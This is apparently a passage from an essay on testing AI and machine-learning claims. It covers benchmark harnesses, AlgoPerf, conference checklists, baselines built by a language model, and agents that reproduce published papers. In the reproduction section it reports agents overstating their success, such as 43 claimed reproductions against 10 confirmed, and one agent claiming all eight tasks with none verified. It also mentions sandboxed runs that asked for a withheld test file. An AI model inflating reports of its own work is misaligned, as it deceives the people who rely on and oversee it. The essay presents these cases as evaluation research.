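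8. Publish every answer, including those from abandoned runs. Readers can then see how many attempts lie behind the headline, and others can rescore the answers.

In the invented breakdown of A's 3-point lead, correcting errors removes 0.4 points, tuning B removes 1.0 and testing both under equal conditions removes 0.6. Using fresh questions and ending selective reporting remove 0.3 each, which leaves 0.4 points. Chance had lowered A's measured lead by 0.1, so its real lead is 0.5 points, but confirming that would take nearly 60,000 questions. On a test of ordinary length, A's lead would fall within the range expected from chance.

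### Shared harnesses and released outputs

A shared evaluation harness uses the same prompts and scoring code for every model. This seems to work well on simple question-and-answer tests, where Epoch AI's results closely matched eight published GPQA Diamond scores. In relational learning, the ranking of three methods reversed when they were tested in a common framework, RelArena. But a fault in a shared harness affects everyone who uses it, and a harness can lack a tool that a particular model needs, such as gpt-oss-120b's editing tool.

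A standard reporting format is an easy way to guard against that problem. If OpenAI had listed its tools, Mavrin would not have had to work them out from the model's behaviour. But people can still fill in the format untruthfully, and a fully described comparison can still be unfair.

Releasing answers and weights has a better record. Yu and colleagues used the released answers to re-mark the leading agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified without running the agents. Tu and colleagues could separate real gains in mathematics from empty ones because the developers had released their trained models. Storing answers costs little. The bigger drawbacks are that rivals can study released weights and that published answers may end up in the next model's training data. Released answers also don't show how many other runs a team discarded.

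### Hidden tests and blind contests

ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles secret and runs the tests itself. Testing on them ruled out the worst kind of overfitting in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, but only further experiments showed why the model did well.

Keeping the puzzles secret limits which models can be tested, and it ruled out Claude Fable 5. It also prevents outsiders from checking for flawed questions.

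CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and independent assessors compare the teams' predictions with the measured structures. Nobody can have trained on the answers, and each team has to say in advance which of its predictions it considers best. This is why AlphaFold 2's large lead in the 2020 contest convinced biologists quickly.

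However, a contest every two years is slow for a fast-moving field, and it has few targets. Teams may use as much computing and human expertise as they like, so a win doesn't show which part of a system was responsible. Once the structures are public, they become an ordinary benchmark, and developers have to rely on training cutoffs again.

### Competitions with a fixed tuning budget

AlgoPerf is a competition for training algorithms, run on fixed hardware. Entrants supply the algorithm and may not change the model. The organisers measure how long training takes to reach a target score on tasks such as translation and speech recognition. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first round, which drew 18 entries.

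Under one set of rules, each algorithm got five tuning trials per task, with settings drawn from ranges that its entrant had fixed for all tasks. The organisers repeated this five times with different seeds and took the median. They also ran altered versions of several tasks, and an algorithm that failed on one lost its score for the original task too. The winner, a version of Shampoo, trained models about 28% faster than a tuned variant of AdamW. Under stricter rules that allowed no outside tuning, only one entry beat the baseline, by about 8%.

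These gains are real but far smaller than the twofold speedups reported in many optimizer papers, which is similar to what careful re-tests of AdamW found. Equal budgets and fixed hardware evidently remove a lot of false progress, but testing this way takes a lot of compute. Scoring all the entries took about 49,240 hours on eight-GPU machines, or nearly 400,000 GPU-hours.

A later round shows another benefit of running the entries centrally. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 entries that each had to use one configuration for all nine tasks. An entry named after AdEMAMix came second. Its distinctive component was set to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so it hardly took effect. The entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW, and it beat almost every newer method, but a reader who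 saw only its name on the leaderboard would have credited AdEMAMix.

Fixed rules can also understate how good a method is. Muon came sixth in this round, but an algorithm that narrowly misses a target gets no credit for that task. When the researchers made every target 12% easier, Muon rose to first. They also tried 100 configurations each for Muon and NAdamW, a relative of AdamW, and scored their average speed. Muon led by 1.97 to 1.51 with the best configuration for each task, but NAdamW led by 0.99 to 0.93 when one configuration had to serve all tasks. A single ranking would therefore mislead some users, because Muon is the better choice for those who can tune for each task and NAdamW is probably better for those who can't.

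The same algorithm can get different scores. One Muon entry scored 0.42 and another 0.28, mostly because they used different settings.

### Conference checklists

Several large AI conferences ask authors to complete a checklist about their code, data and experiments. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to assess 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, but the rise began before the conferences introduced checklists.

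Before NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, the share of papers with open code was growing by 5.0 percentage points a year. Afterwards it grew by 4.9. Annual growth in the share that described their hardware rose from 0.8 points to 11.7. The checklist may well have prompted authors to add details that are easy to write down, but there is no sign that it sped up code sharing. Other changes in the field could explain part of either trend.

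Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They based this on success rates from an earlier study rather than re-running the papers themselves. In that study, researchers reproduced 6 of 7 papers with code and data and 5 of 15 with data alone. These samples are too small to support a precise figure, though shared code plausibly helps.

Conferences rarely check the answers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with any code released for them. Code was available for 87, but the agent found the code behind every result it traced for only 8 papers. It reported 609 discrepancies. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these and judged 1.7% to be incorrect, and 10% to be either incorrect or trivial. The review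 did not measure how many discrepancies the agent missed.

A checklist takes authors little effort to complete and catches missing information, but it does not catch a weak baseline or leaked test data, because authors can answer every question honestly without knowing about either problem.

### Simple rivals built by a language model

Building a strong baseline takes work that reviewers rarely have time for. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to build baselines for 36 prediction tasks, including predicting how well a substance dissolves and where a protein sits in a cell. The tasks came from papers that introduced deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals.

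For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data, the test inputs without their answers, and a description. It had to write one program, which could run for 30 minutes on four processors without a GPU or any pretrained weights. The researchers made five independent attempts per task and used the median score, which avoids the exaggeration that comes from picking the best. They then calculated how much of the published method's advantage the baseline recovered:

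baseline strength = (baseline score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a predictor that always gives the same answer, such as the average, or applies a fixed rule. In one task, predicting finger forces from nerve and muscle recordings, the trivial predictor's typical error is 5.59 and the published method's is 1.95. The automatic baseline did slightly better than the published method, with a strength of 1.01, equivalent to an error of about 1.91.

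Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. On 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method, and on six it recovered less than half of the advantage. In 23 of the 180 attempts, the program crashed before making predictions. Counting those crashes as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

Leakage could have produced these results, so the researchers took several precautions:

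- They kept the test answers outside the container (an isolated software environment) in which the model worked.
- They cut off the internet except for a relay to Anthropic's servers, and the relay blocked web searches.
- They excluded pretrained weights, which might come from models that had trained on the test data.
- They audited the logs of every attempt in the main and side experiments. Eight attempts had asked for a withheld file, and the file was absent each time.

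None of this prevents Claude from remembering a dataset from its training, but a side experiment on nine tasks suggests that such memories played a small part. The median strength was 0.88 when Claude had the paper and all the data, and 0.17 when it had only the abstract and the test inputs, with no training examples. A model that had memorised the test answers should have done much better with the restricted inputs. Claude could still have remembered which kinds of method suit which problems.

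Some of these baselines are not very simple. The prompt asked only for a reasonable model, and 47 of the 157 working programs used the neural network library PyTorch. The comparison is also unmatched, because Ellington and colleagues used published scores for the deep-learning methods instead of re-running them. For 13 tasks, they compared a result on one split of the data with a single published figure from a study that had used several splits. The 12 ties and wins are therefore good reasons to re-test those methods, but they don't refute them.

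A poor automatic baseline is even weaker evidence that the published method is needed. In the finger-force task, the description called for a separate model for each person and direction of movement. Without that instruction, Claude's baseline had a strength of 0.15 instead of 1.01.

### AI agents that re-run published results

Agents can also repeat a paper's experiments on a scale that human volunteers can't match. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), now an official track at NeurIPS, accepted 16 papers this year. Hugging Face and AlphaXiv organised a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that automated judges found at least one confirmed claim in 51% of the papers and at least one refuted or disputed claim in 23%.

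Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the refutations were wrong, so the 23% is not a failure rate. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) mentions one refutation that the organisers withdrew because the agent had mixed up units of time in its comparison.

False successes are common when agents grade themselves. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents one central result to reproduce from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Across the 400 attempts, the agents reported 128 successes, but a separate language model that inspected their logs and outputs confirmed only 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43 successes and achieved 10. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the results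 could be verified.

The agents' success depended heavily on what was released with each paper. The best agent for each kind of paper reproduced 41% of results when it had code, data and weights, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so these figures probably understate what the strongest agents can do. The average cost was $12.21 per attempt and $66 per confirmed reproduction.

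*False failures* are just as important for anyone who wants to challenge a claim. Dong and colleagues used an agent to check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers for the conference STAI-X. The agent got no fresh results in 85 cases, but in 68 of those it judged that the authors had nothing to clarify or repair. A run may fail only because it takes too long for the conference's budget or needs private data. However, three of the 48 successful runs revealed something that needed attention.

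In repeated audits of ten papers, the agent asked for action on 58% of results when the checklist contained the authors' explanations and on 72% when it was blank. After human review, the conference sent out 20 requests and kept papers with unresolved requests out of the proceedings. It eventually closed all 20, although some results remained unverified.

Agents' mistakes explain a modest share of failed reproductions in some fields. In the October 2026 version of *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, the agent failed to reproduce 420 of 2,190 claims from cancer research. Problems with the data accounted for 59.8% of those failures and errors by the agent for 11.4%. But in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), an agent failed on several papers whose results its developers had good reason to trust, and they warn against treating its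 failures as refutations.

A third kind of error is a missed fault. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a test in which automated checkers with access to the logs noticed nearly all planted crashes but fewer mismatches between paper and code. An agent that repeats an experiment exactly will also repeat its flaws, so it would have reproduced the low baselines caused by the DeepSpeed bug and reported them as confirmed.

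Agents are therefore most useful for sorting claims. If an agent logs a successful reproduction and someone else checks it, that is decent evidence that the code produces the reported number. If the agent fails to reproduce the result, a person, preferably one of the original authors, should review the failure before anyone publishes it.

### The case against heavy requirements

A small university group can't pay for a competition like AlgoPerf, or for ten runs of two models on SWE-bench Verified, which would cost about $17,000. If conferences demanded such tests, fewer small groups could publish, and the companies with the most computing would set the standard. But much of the useful work takes little time or computing. Five tuning attempts recovered most of the lost performance in Akhtar and colleagues' small models, and looking up the best published score for a baseline takes almost no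 effort. An automatic baseline takes half an hour on four processors, and the repeated audits for STAI-X typically took 40 minutes per paper. A group that can't afford more can make a narrower claim, for example that its method wins at one model size.

Re-testing also delays publication, and a record may be beaten within a month. Researchers can avoid most of the delay by posting the method immediately and claiming "state of the art" only after someone has done the comparison. Skipping the test doesn't save the field time overall, because other teams then waste time building on gains that aren't real.

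The objection that standard setups penalise unusual methods is harder to answer. Muon's sixth place and gpt-oss-120b's low score are both examples, and a researcher with a new idea may reasonably fear that a common harness will understate its benefits. Running each system in both the standard setup and its developers' preferred one addresses much of this problem, but it roughly doubles the cost of testing and still requires the developers to disclose their setup.

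The sensible compromise is to require more evidence for bigger claims. Everyone can release their model's answers and report the settings and number of attempts. Full matched re-tests make sense for claims that will influence many other people's choices, and the companies that make the most prominent claims can usually afford them.

### Questions to ask about a new claim

Few announcements answer all of these questions. A missing answer is a reason to wait for a re-test, and doesn't make the claim false.

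1. Which exact versions did the claimants compare, and is the winning version the one people can use?
2. Did they run the rival themselves, and does its score match the best published one?
3. Did both systems get the same tools, attempts, computing and tuning?
4. Is the lead larger than chance would explain, counting both the questions and the runs?
5. How many versions, prompts and benchmarks did they try before choosing what to report?
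6. Could either system have seen the test questions?
7. How well does a simple method do on the same test?
8. Has anyone without a stake in the result run both systems, and if not, what prevents it?
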